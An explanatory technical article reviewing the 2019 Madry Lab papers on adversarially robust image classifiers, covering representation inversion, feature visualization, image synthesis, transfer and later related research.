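# Robust classifiers as feature priors and image synthesizers: the Madry Lab's 2019 papers

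## What is a robust classifier, and how can robustness act as a prior?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "insect". In 2013 researchers showed that they could make accurate classifiers fail with changes too small for a person to see. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. The most widely studied defense is adversarial training, which trains the network on each example after applying the most harmful small change an attack can find. A network trained this way is called a robust model, and the same kind of network trained without adversarial training is called a standard model.

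In 2019 six MIT researchers (Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras, Brandon Tran and Aleksander Mądry, who led the group) argued in two papers that robust models are useful for reasons largely unrelated to defending against attacks. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom et al., 2019) examined a network's representation R(x), the activations of its second-to-last layer for an input x, which the last layer classifies linearly. It reported that plain gradient descent could approximately recover an image from a robust model's representation and could show what the components of that representation respond to. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar et al., 2019) used one robust classifier per dataset to generate and edit images.

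Both papers built on an observation in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). In that paper, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues changed test images step by step to raise a classifier's loss, which measures how wrong its prediction is. They allowed much larger changes than in training. On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet photo collection grouped into nine broad animal classes, the limit was an ℓ2 distance of 40, compared with 1 in training. (The ℓ2 distance between two images is the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixel values.) The images changed using a standard model looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those changed using a robust model showed visible features of another class and could often pass for members of it. Input gradients are now called perceptually aligned if following them adds recognizable features of a target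 class. The 2018 paper showed example pictures but did not measure what viewers saw in them.

### Predictive features that people do not notice

In the other forerunner, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that standard models behave so differently because image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that people do not perceive. Their definitions are for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even after an adversary has picked the worst allowed perturbation of every image. A useful, non-robust feature meets only the first condition.

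To show that such features exist, they built a training set that looks entirely mislabeled. They took an image of one class, say a dog, and perturbed it slightly until a standard model classified it as another, say a cat. They then labeled the image "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new classifier on it, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled images. When they chose the new labels at random, the classifier scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet. Training on the original data gave 95.3% and 96.6%.

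A stricter version relabeled every class by a fixed rule, so everything a person could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7% and 64.4%, compared with 10% for guessing on CIFAR-10. This version matters because Gabriel Goh showed, in a response to the paper, that the perturbations in the random version can leak a little robust information. The result does not cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new classifier learns nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that brittleness can have other causes.

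They also ran the reverse experiment. For each training image, they started from an unrelated picture and searched for an image with nearly the same representation in a robust model. Standard training on these substitutes, without adversarial examples, produced a classifier with good accuracy both on clean images and under attack. So much of a model's brittleness comes from the features available in its training data, and a robust model's representation can filter those features. This kind of search is called representation inversion, and Engstrom and colleagues later studied it directly.

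Standard training does not favor the features that people use. In *Are All Features Created Equal?*, a talk on this line of work, Mądry illustrated this by replacing the labels "dog" and "cat" with the nonsense words "tap" and "toc". To a procedure that only maximizes accuracy, the original labels are just as meaningless, and an ear is no better as evidence than a faint texture with the same predictive power. Any preference for the ear has to come from the people who design the training.

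### The two training objectives

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that the later papers use. Write L(θ; x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with label y, and E for the average over the data. The two objectives are:

Standard training: minimize over θ the value of E[ L(θ; x, y) ]

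Robust training: minimize over θ the value of E[ max L(θ; x + δ, y) ], where the maximum runs over all changes δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

The perturbation budget ε is the largest allowed change to an input. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the inputs the attack produces.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a gradient step on the input and then returns it to the allowed set of images. One step of adversarial training in Engstrom and colleagues starts with a batch of 256 labeled images and adds a small random perturbation to each. Holding the weights fixed, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves each image a distance of 0.5 in the direction that raises the loss. If the total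 change is now longer than ε = 3, the program shrinks it back to length 3. It does this seven times. It then computes the gradient with respect to the weights, using the perturbed images and their original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those images. Because the weights have changed, the next batch needs fresh perturbations. Each update therefore takes eight gradient computations, where standard training takes one.

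The scheme works only if PGD rarely misses much worse perturbations. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at perturbations far apart from one another, but the losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. The results are good evidence but not proof, since every restart could have missed an isolated, much worse perturbation.

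A budget of 3 is small. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 values between 0 and 1, so spreading the budget evenly gives a root-mean-square change of 3/√150,528, or about 0.008 per value. That is about 2 levels on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. An attack could instead concentrate the budget on a patch of 10 × 10 pixels and shift every value there by about 44 levels. People could well see that change, but they would still name the same animal, which is what matters below.

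### The prior argument

In statistics, a prior is what one assumes before seeing the data. Engstrom and colleagues use the word more loosely, to mean a constraint that people choose to place on which features a model can learn. A model that does well on the robust objective must be nearly invariant to every change within the budget. People's judgments are also invariant to these changes, so the model shares more invariances with human perception than a standard model does, which should encourage it to use similar features. Engstrom and colleagues compare this with convolutional layers, which engineers introduced so that a network would treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

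If training succeeds, the claim about shared invariances is close to true by construction. Inferring shared features from shared invariances is more speculative, because two systems can ignore the same small changes and still rely on different features.

A linear classifier with a single feature, though far simpler than any network in the papers, illustrates how robustness can act as a prior. The centers of two classes lie at +μ and −μ along a direction of unit length, and the classifier labels an image by which side of zero it falls on. The margin of a class center, its distance from the boundary, is μ. An adversary who can move an image by at most ε does the most damage by pushing it straight toward the boundary, which reduces the margin to μ − ε. If μ is larger than ε, the feature still separates the class centers under attack. If μ is smaller, the adversary can push each center across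 the boundary, and any weight on the feature makes the worst case worse. Standard training rewards using the feature however small μ is, as long as the noise along that direction is smaller still, but robust training stops rewarding it once μ is below ε.

Against an ℓ2 adversary, the sharp cut-off depends on there being only one feature. With several perpendicular features, the adversary has to divide its budget among them, and weak features can still contribute in combination. If the adversary can instead change every pixel value by up to ε at once (an ℓ∞ budget), each feature has a sharp cut-off again. Tsipras and colleagues observed this cut-off in linear classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier put weight even on pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the robust one put none on pixels whose correlation was below a threshold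 set by ε.

For the ℓ2 case, Ilyas and colleagues worked out what replaces the cut-off. Their two classes are Gaussian clouds centered at +μ and −μ. When the directions are independent, the standard classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance σ². Robust training (in a slightly relaxed form of the problem) learns the same means but replaces each variance with a larger one:

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

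Here λ is a number that falls as the budget grows. For example, two directions separate the classes equally well if one has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and the other has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. After adjusting for spread, the standard classifier relies on them equally. When 1/λ is 0.5, the robust classifier's variances are about 1.87 and 0.58, and the first direction counts about thirty times as much as the second by the same measure. The angle between the classifier's input gradient and the line joining the class centers also shrinks, from 79 degrees in the standard case to 12 degrees in the robust case. Ilyas and colleagues proved a general, worst-case version of this alignment, which is the simplest available model of why following a robust gradient might move an image toward another class.

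Both calculations concern linear classifiers. In a deep network, ignoring small changes does not by itself determine behavior far from the data. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that the robust objective directly constrains predictions only within small neighborhoods of natural images. The searches in the 2019 papers go well beyond these neighborhoods. When Engstrom and colleagues inverted representations, they allowed changes of up to 1,000, which is no limit at all because two images of this size can be at most 388 apart. They observed that training with a small ε changed the representation globally, an experimental finding that the prior argument does not predict.

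### The cost in accuracy

A model that cannot use non-robust features loses any accuracy those features added on clean images. Engstrom and colleagues measured this drop for ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, using an attack of 20 PGD steps at ε = 3. Increasing the steps to 100 made little difference.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
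| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Robust | 57.90% | 35.16% |
| Restricted ImageNet (9 classes) | Standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet (9 classes) | Robust | 92.39% | 81.91% |

Robust training lowered accuracy by 18 points on the full dataset and by under 6 on the easier one. Image synthesis still worked with a less accurate classifier, as Santurkar and colleagues remark that the one they used for their ImageNet samples was only 45% accurate.

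Tsipras and colleagues had already shown that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable for some data. In their example, one feature matches the label 95% of the time and is too large for the adversary to flip. Many other features are individually weak but together give more than 99% accuracy, and a small change to each of them reverses the prediction they give together. Any classifier that reaches 99% accuracy on such data scores at most 19% under attack, however much data it learns from. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature scores 95% with or without an attack. The pattern was similar on real data. A standard CIFAR-10 model scored 92.20%, while robust models scored 91.77%, 88.38% and 75.75% for ℓ2 budgets of 20/255, 80/255 and 320/255. Whether the trade-off is unavoidable for natural images is a separate question. Ilyas and colleagues describe data on which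 standard training picks a brittle classifier even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

The table's figures date from 2019, and robust models have improved a great deal since. Reznik and colleagues list 21 newer robust ImageNet classifiers, with clean accuracy between 69.6% and 79.7% on a sample of 1,000 images. The best of them, a large transformer network called Swin-L, has 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and its clean accuracy is higher than that of the standard ResNet-50 of 2019. The scores under attack are not directly comparable with the older ones, because the newer models are tested with an ℓ∞ budget, which lets each pixel value change by up to 4/255. Changing every value by the full amount gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6, twice what Engstrom and colleagues allowed, but the ℓ∞ budget rules out the larger changes to a few values that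 an ℓ2 budget permits.

Standard models have improved too, so robust models still tend to have lower clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet models with standard models of the same architecture and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average, ranging from 20.5 points lower to 0.4 points higher. Many of the standard scores came from the original training recipes rather than improved later ones, so the real gap may be somewhat wider.

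## What can be recovered from a robust model's representation?

Engstrom and colleagues began with a search that goes wrong on standard models. They took two test images, a source x₁ and a target x₂, and looked for a change δ to the source that would make its representation match the target's:

minimize over δ the value of ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

On a standard model, gradient descent can easily alter a source image so that its representation nearly matches a target image's, while the image still looks almost the same to a person. For example, a photo of a dog can be given nearly the same representation as a photo of a crab and still look like a dog. The representation must therefore record something other than what people see in a picture.

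ResNet-50 reduces the 150,528 values of an image to a representation of 2,048 numbers. Some different images must therefore have the same representation, and training can only affect which ones.

When Engstrom and colleagues ran the same search on a robust model, the result had the target's main visible features, though it was not an exact copy. This held whether the search started from different source images or from random noise. The program computes the target's representation, R(x₂), once and then takes 10,000 gradient steps of size 1 on the pixels, with no effective limit on the total change.

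This objective has no term that favors natural-looking images. Earlier researchers who inverted standard networks either added such a term or trained a second network to do the inverting. Both methods bring in information about images that the network under study may not contain.

### Two harder tests of inversion

Robust training keeps predictions stable within a distance of 3, so it might only have pushed the misleading matches slightly farther away. To check, Engstrom and colleagues repeated the search with a cap r on the distance from the source and recorded how much of the gap to the target remained:

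the minimum, over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r, of ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂ / ‖R(x₂)‖₂

This ratio gets close to zero for the standard model while the image is still near the source, but for the robust model only when r is far larger than 3. Even under a tight cap, where the match is poor, some visible features of the target appear in the image.

They took this as a sign that, for a robust model, two images may need similar content to have similar representations. The curve supports a weaker claim because it shows only what PGD found, and PGD may have missed a nearby match. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of similarity in content, since raising every pixel value by 0.1 moves an image by about 39 without changing the animal in it.

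The other test used images unlike those in the training data. Engstrom and colleagues took a network trained to sort photos into nine animal classes and inverted its representations of images from other ImageNet classes and of structured random patterns. The reconstructions still resembled the targets. This is the more surprising of the two results, because a network could sort the nine classes correctly while discarding most of what distinguishes one unfamiliar object from another.

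Later work found the same effect in CLIP, a very different kind of model that places images and captions in a common embedding space. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used one training method that needs no class labels. It adjusts a copy of CLIP until the copy's embedding of an attacked image stays close to the original model's embedding of the clean image. They then started from a plain gray picture and changed it so that its embedding pointed in the same direction as a chosen photo's. With standard CLIP, this produced noise, while the robust copy produced a recognizable reconstruction. The effect therefore does not depend on ResNet-50 or on learning a list of classes.

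They also measured whether images with similar representations look alike to people, which Engstrom and colleagues had judged only from pictures. The NIGHTS dataset records people's judgments of which of two images is more similar to a third. One standard CLIP model matched these judgments 85.1% of the time, and its robust version matched them 91.1% of the time. Across the CLIP models and datasets they tried, the gain was 3 to 7 percentage points. For DINO, another widely used image model, the gain on NIGHTS was only 0.7 points (from 90.2% to 90.9%), so how much robustness helps depends on the model.

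The effect may extend beyond images. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), researchers embedded 100 captions with standard and robust text encoders and tried to recover the words from the embeddings. The robust encoders gave better reconstructions on all four measures.

### Moving between two images

An average of two photos, pixel by pixel, looks like one ghostly picture laid over another. Engstrom and colleagues averaged the representations instead and then searched for an image to match:

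minimize over x the value of ‖λ·R(x₁) + (1 − λ)·R(x₂) − R(x)‖₂

Here λ runs from 0 to 1 in equal steps, and each value gives one image. The first and last images are reconstructions of the original photos. With a robust model, the images changed gradually from one subject to the other without ghosting. With a standard model, the intermediate images looked much like the pixel average from which the search started. The method works on any two photos, whereas the image generators of the time could interpolate only between pictures they had generated.

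A point halfway between two representations may not correspond to a plausible picture, but a later finding suggests why it often might. *Brain-like representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks* (2023) traced the path that successive movie frames take through a network's layers and found that robust networks made the path straighter, while other networks did not. If the path between two frames is nearly straight, the point halfway between their representations lies close to the representation of a real frame. This only covers frames from the same scene, though, and Engstrom and colleagues also interpolated between unrelated photos.

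### Visualizing and adding single features

Feature visualization is a search for an image that strongly activates one chosen component of a network. For component i of the representation, Engstrom and colleagues started from an image x₀ and solved:

maximize over δ the value of R(x₀ + δ)ᵢ

To increase the value of a single component of the representation, Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps of size 1, starting from photos or from noise, and again added no term to make the images look better. On a standard network, the component's value rose, but the picture either stayed close to the starting image or filled with patterns that are hard to make out. On a robust network, recognizable features appeared, and a given component produced the same kind of feature from every starting point. For two randomly chosen components, they also found the same features in the test photos that activated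 each component most.

People who visualize standard networks usually regularize the search, for example by shifting and rotating the image at random between steps. Engstrom and colleagues compared their results with regularized visualizations of two standard networks, GoogLeNet and VGG16. These looked better than unregularized ones but still did not show clear concepts in the representation layer. The comparison is loose because the networks differ in architecture as well as training. Maximizing a component also reveals only what activates it most, so the component may respond, less strongly, to something unrelated.

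The same search can edit a photo if it stops early. Engstrom and colleagues start from the photo, increase one component of the representation, and stop as soon as it exceeds all the others. In their examples, this added stripes or red limbs to an animal and left most of the picture intact. The stopping rule is a heuristic. Components may differ in their typical values, so the rule can produce a small edit for one feature and a large edit for another. Santurkar and colleagues developed this kind of editing much further.

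### Which network do the pictures describe?

Almost all of this evidence is pictures that the authors and their readers judged by eye. Engstrom and colleagues gave summary numbers only for the models' accuracy and the capped search, and they did not ask independent observers what they saw in the pictures. Other researchers later did this with inverted images.

Even taken at face value, the pictures describe only the robust network. Visualizing a robust replacement for a deployed standard classifier reveals little about the deployed model, because the replacement does not rely on many of the features that the deployed model uses. In particular, it will not show whether the deployed model uses imperceptible patterns.

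Inversion is better justified when the robust network is itself the object of study. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) used it to examine small networks trained to imitate a robust teacher. Reconstructions kept clear object shapes for the samples that the small networks could learn, but not for the rest.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses robust features to show how a photo would have to change for a standard classifier to give a different answer. A separate image generator produces a sequence of pictures leading from the photo to an example of the other class. The method first adjusts the intermediate pictures so that each step changes a robust network's features as little as possible. It then adjusts the last picture too, bringing it closer to the original photo while ensuring that the standard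 classifier still places it in the other class. The method uses the robust network only to measure distance. The explanation is about the standard classifier, but its appearance also depends on the generator and the robust network.

The failed searches also don't show that standard networks discard the image. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, trained a generator to reconstruct images from the features of five networks, including the recent models ConvNeXt and DINOv3. Its reconstructions were perceptually more faithful than those of earlier methods. They used grids of features that preserve the picture's layout and can hold far more information than ResNet-50's 2,048 numbers. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) describes a similar experiment on CLIP, where the features had 14 × 14 × 768 values, exactly as many as the image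 itself. Perera and colleagues also point out that features don't determine every detail, so the generator has to invent some.

A trained generator has learned what images look like, so it produces a plausible image that fits the features and excludes misleading matches. A plain gradient search accepts any image that fits. Its failure on a standard network means that imperceptible patterns can imitate the features of a real object, but the features may still contain plenty of information about real photos.

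### Adding the prior during the search

Feature visualization for standard networks has improved since 2019. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes an image's activations resemble those of real photos instead of maximizing a component's value. Its references are 50 random photos of a class or, for an inner component, the 50 image patches that activate it most. The method sorts the activations in each channel of several layers, averages the sorted lists over the references, and adjusts the new image until its own sorted activations match. This discourages repeated patterns, because real photos rarely produce so many high activations at once. For inner components, it also weights each activation by its relevance to the component, so that grass behind a bird does not appear in the picture of a beak.

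In the main VITAL user study, 58 people rated how well visualizations matched a class name or a set of photos, and described other visualizations in their own words. VITAL scored higher than the competing methods on all three tasks. The photo-matching task somewhat favors VITAL, because the photos were chosen for strongly activating the component, and VITAL builds its images from patches chosen the same way.

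A second, more informative study tested whether visualizations helped 42 people predict how covering part of an image would affect a component of a standard ResNet-50. For inner components, they were right 95.24% of the time with VITAL, 88.89% with MACO, an earlier method, and 87.30% with an older one based on Fourier transforms. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, which would make VITAL's lead over MACO eight answers. People also did quite well with the older methods, so less attractive visualizations can still be useful.

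VITAL recovers stripes, ears and legs from components in the last hidden layer of a standard ResNet-50. Engstrom and colleagues had found that layer's features barely recognizable, even with regularization. Other components it visualizes mix unrelated things, such as burritos and dogs' bodies. Standard networks are therefore easier to visualize than the 2019 comparison suggested. Neither user study included a robust network, so they don't show which approach gives people a better understanding.

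Robust training builds in a preference about images by requiring that small changes to an image leave the prediction alone, and the search adds nothing to it. VITAL leaves the network unchanged and draws on real photos during the search. Görgün and colleagues tested how much the choice of photos matters by adding pictures from other classes to the reference set. CLIP assigned 66.62% of the visualizations to the intended class with a clean set, and 47.30% with 20 wrong pictures added. ResNet-50, the network being visualized, still assigned 99.93% of the images from the contaminated set to the intended class, so its predictions did not reveal that the reference photos had changed the result. VITAL is still the more relevant tool for explaining a deployed standard model, provided the reference photos are well chosen.

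### Transfer to new tasks

If robust features are more general, they should be useful for tasks the network was not trained on. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues tested this on 12 image datasets in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). When they kept an ImageNet network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its representation, robust networks had higher average accuracy than standard ones on all 12 datasets. The gain was large on CIFAR-10 (95.50% against 81.29%) and CIFAR-100 (81.16% against 60.08%), but on three other datasets it was under a quarter of a percentage point.

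Retraining the whole network on the new task, which usually works better, removed most of the advantage. The robust network still led by 3 points on CIFAR-100, but by no more than 1.4 on any other dataset, and the standard network was very slightly ahead on two. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer called the improvement marginal.

The best perturbation budget also varied, from 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100 to about ten times less for most of the other datasets. The networks that transferred best to those other datasets were only slightly robust, much less so than the ones Engstrom and colleagues had inverted. Salman and colleagues suspect that a large budget removes fine details that some tasks need. CIFAR images have few such details to lose because they are tiny and have to be enlarged for an ImageNet network. The transfer results therefore only weakly support the idea that the features people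 can recognize are also the most useful.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that robustness itself can carry over to new tasks, for a simplified kind of transformer that learns tasks from examples in its input. After adversarial pretraining, a deep enough model approaches the lowest possible error under attack on unseen tasks without further training. The tasks all come from one family of Gaussian mixtures, so the proof does not cover photographs.

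### The privacy cost

A network whose features are easy to turn back into pictures may also reveal more about the people in its training data. In the attacks researchers study, the attacker uses the trained model and a separate image generator to try to produce a recognizable likeness of someone the model was trained to identify. This differs from representation inversion because the attacker does not have the representation of a particular photo.

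Smith, Torp and Breuer compared 13 ways of training face classifiers, including several designed to protect privacy, in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026). The more robust a model was to adversarial examples, the more recognizable the faces reconstructed from it tended to be. An earlier study, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), had found this pattern in three defenses. Smith and colleagues found that it held much more widely once they stopped relying on a single fixed attack, but leave open whether any practical defense can avoid the tradeoff between privacy and robustness.

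Smith and colleagues used neural networks, not people, to judge likeness, and their results depend on which network they used. A standard network recognized fewer of the faces reconstructed from adversarially trained models than of those from an unprotected model, while a robust network recognized more. Smith and colleagues treat neither result as the truth. Croce and colleagues, however, provide some direct evidence from images. When they searched for pictures to match a written prompt, their robust CLIP models produced likenesses of real people and famous paintings that CLIP had memorized.

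## How does a robust classifier make images, and why does it work?

To generate an image, Santurkar and colleagues start from a random blur and change its pixels until a robust classifier assigns a high probability to the chosen class. The classifier was trained only to label photos, and the method uses no other network.

The search itself is deterministic, so any variety has to come from the starting image, or seed. For each class, they shrank the training photos to 56 × 56 pixels, fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the pixel values, drew a random image from it and enlarged the result to 224 × 224. An ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training photos, far fewer than the 9,408 values in such a thumbnail, so a seed is roughly a random blend of the class's own photos. It has plausible colors but little detail. From a seed x₀, PGD then looks for an image of class y:

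minimize over x the value of L(x, y), with ‖x − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε

For ImageNet, PGD took 60 steps of size 1 with ε = 40, about 13 times the training budget of 3. A change of 40, spread evenly over the image, alters each channel value by about 0.10, or 26 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. For CIFAR-10, ε was 30, which is 60 times the training budget of 0.5. The gradients therefore remain useful for changes much larger than those the classifier was trained to resist.

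This was the classifier with 45% accuracy, not the 57.90% model of the companion paper, although both papers give the same training budget.

### Editing with the same search

Small changes to the starting image and the objective turn generation into other tasks. In the table, m is a mask that equals 1 inside the region to change and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies two images value by value, and λ sets how strongly the search discourages changes to the rest of the image.

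| Task | Starting image x₀ | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | Photo with a missing patch | Minimize L(x, y) + λ‖(x₀ − x) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₂ |
| Image-to-image translation | Photo from one group, such as horses | Minimize L(x, y) for the other group, such as zebras |
| Super-resolution | Small photo, crudely enlarged | Minimize L(x, y), staying close to x₀ |
| Sketch-to-image | Hand drawing | Minimize L(x, y) for a chosen class |
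| Feature painting | Photo | Maximize R(x)ᵢ − λ‖(x₀ − x) ⊙ (1 − m)‖ |

For inpainting, Santurkar and colleagues replaced a random 60 × 60 patch, about 7% of the photo, with the average color. The search needs the photo's class, which the classifier can usually predict from the damaged photo. Some failed results looked plausible but differed from the original, and others were obviously wrong. Like feature visualization, feature painting maximizes one component of the representation, but only inside a region the user selects. It can add grass or sky to part of a photo.

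The appendix lists 0.1 steps of size 720 for inpainting, and one step of size 50 or 40 for super-resolution. The columns for step count and step size are almost certainly swapped, so repeating the experiments would take 720 steps of size 0.1 for inpainting, and 50 or 40 steps of size 1 for super-resolution.

Super-resolution is the one editing task with a numerical comparison. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how close a reconstruction is to the true image. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals 10·log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error. On Restricted ImageNet photos shrunk eightfold, the robust classifier reached a PSNR of 21.53, against 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, a standard way of enlarging images by smoothing between pixels. The confidence intervals do not overlap, but the typical pixel error was only about 3% smaller. The search also used the photo's class,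 which bicubic interpolation does not. The visible benefit was sharper detail in the parts of the picture that matter for the class.

For image translation, Santurkar and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each pair of groups, without matching photos of the same scene. One classifier, trained with an ℓ∞ budget on horses and zebras, associated "horse" with "blue sky", and turning zebras into horses did not work. Robust training discourages features that a small perturbation can erase, but a blue sky is large and easy to see, so the robust objective does not penalize relying on it. They suggest using richer datasets, in which the background alone would not distinguish the classes. Their ℓ2-trained classifiers produced reasonable translations on the same horse and zebra photos.

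### How good are the generated images?

Two common measures of image quality both rely on Inception, a standard image classifier. The Inception Score is

exp( E[ KL( p(y | x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

where p(y | x) is Inception's list of class probabilities for a generated image x, p(y) is the average of these lists over all generated images, and KL measures how much the two differ. The score is high when Inception is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. It ignores variety within a class, so a generator that drew one perfect dog over and over would lose nothing.

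The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. It takes Inception's internal activations for both sets and computes

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ )

where m₁ and m₂ are the mean activations of the two sets, C₁ and C₂ are their covariance matrices, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. Lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues compared their images with those of BigGAN, then the leading generator. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns by trying to fool a second network that separates its images from real ones.

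| Dataset | Measure | Real images | BigGAN | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Inception Score (higher is better) | 331.9 | 233.1 | 259.0 |
| ImageNet | FID (lower is better) | – | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Inception Score (higher is better) | 11.2 | 9.22 | 7.5 |

The robust classifier beat BigGAN on Inception Score but did much worse on FID. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are themselves adversarial examples, since PGD made them by raising a classifier's confidence. Adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were made for, so Inception is likely to classify these images with high confidence, which raises the Inception Score whether or not they look real. GANs are trained directly to make images that are hard to tell from real data, which FID rewards.

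The explanation is plausible, though they did not test it separately. Image size also affects the comparison, since BigGAN's score of 233.1 is for 256 × 256 images and falls to 166.5 at 128 × 128. FID is the better measure here, and by FID the classifier was a much weaker generator than BigGAN, though it is impressive that it could generate recognizable images at all.

### Why does following the gradient draw an object?

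The effect is not unique to adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) showed this in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* using randomized smoothing, another way to make a classifier robust, which averages a network's predictions over many copies of an image with Gaussian noise added. Their network was trained on noisy photos but never on adversarial examples. When they followed its gradient, averaged over 20 noisy copies at each step, to a distance of up to 40 from the starting image, features of the target class appeared.

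With a noise standard deviation of 1.00, the search tended to produce one coherent object, while at 0.25 it scattered parts of the object around the picture. Even at 0.50, a generated solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes. Kaur and colleagues did not explain why the amount of noise had this effect.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a thin curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A small change to a photo then has a part along the surface, which leads to other natural images, and a part off the surface, which looks like noise. They claim that robust models are mostly insensitive to the second part, a property they call off-manifold robustness.

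The link to gradients takes only a little algebra. For small Gaussian noise u with standard deviation σ, a class score f changes by about ∇f(x)·u, and the average square of this change is σ²‖∇f(x)‖². If the noise can only point off the manifold, the average is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's off-manifold part. Dividing the second by the first gives

(sensitivity to off-manifold noise) / (sensitivity to all noise) = (squared off-manifold part of the gradient) / (squared gradient)

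So if off-manifold noise doesn't affect a classifier's output, its gradient must point almost entirely along the manifold. A short step along that gradient changes a photo into another plausible photo.

Robust training penalizes sensitivity in every direction equally, so it is less obvious why it should have this effect. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the difference between directions comes from the other half of the objective, which is to classify photos correctly. To do that, a network has to respond to some changes along the manifold. It never has to respond to changes off the manifold, because training photos don't differ from one another in that way, so it can lose that sensitivity without becoming less accurate.

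They tested this on CIFAR-10, using an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) to estimate the manifold's directions. To measure alignment, they compared each classifier's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned how to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. As they strengthened robust training, the classifiers passed through three regimes:

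- **Weak robustness:** the classifier is accurate but still sensitive to off-manifold noise, and its gradients look like noise.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness:** off-manifold sensitivity has fallen below on-manifold sensitivity, accuracy is still good, and the gradients are most like the diffusion model's. The name refers to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best that anyone could build with full knowledge of the data.
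- **Excessive robustness:** the classifier also ignores changes along the manifold, so accuracy drops steeply and the gradients become less aligned.

The pattern was similar for three kinds of robust training on CIFAR-10, and alignment also rose and then fell on small ImageNet images. This is good evidence, because a simple "more robustness is better" account would not predict the fall. But Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness, and they take it as a hypothesis that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they follow the class-relevant part of the manifold. The algebra also holds only for small changes to a natural image, whereas generation starts from a blur and changes it a great deal.

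### An explanation in terms of energy

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, treat the classifier as an energy-based model, which assigns low energy to probable inputs and high energy to improbable ones. If f(x)[y] is the network's score for class y before conversion to a probability, they define

E(x, y) = −f(x)[y] and E(x) = −log Σₖ exp( f(x)[k] )

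The usual classification loss is then exactly E(x, y) − E(x). An attack on a photo raises E(x, y), and the training step that follows lowers it at the attacked image. Repeating this many times should leave a broad, flat region of low energy around each real photo. Generation lowers the energy step by step, so it should end up in such a region. In a standard classifier, the low-energy region lies to one side of the real photo, and the same process leads to an unnatural image.

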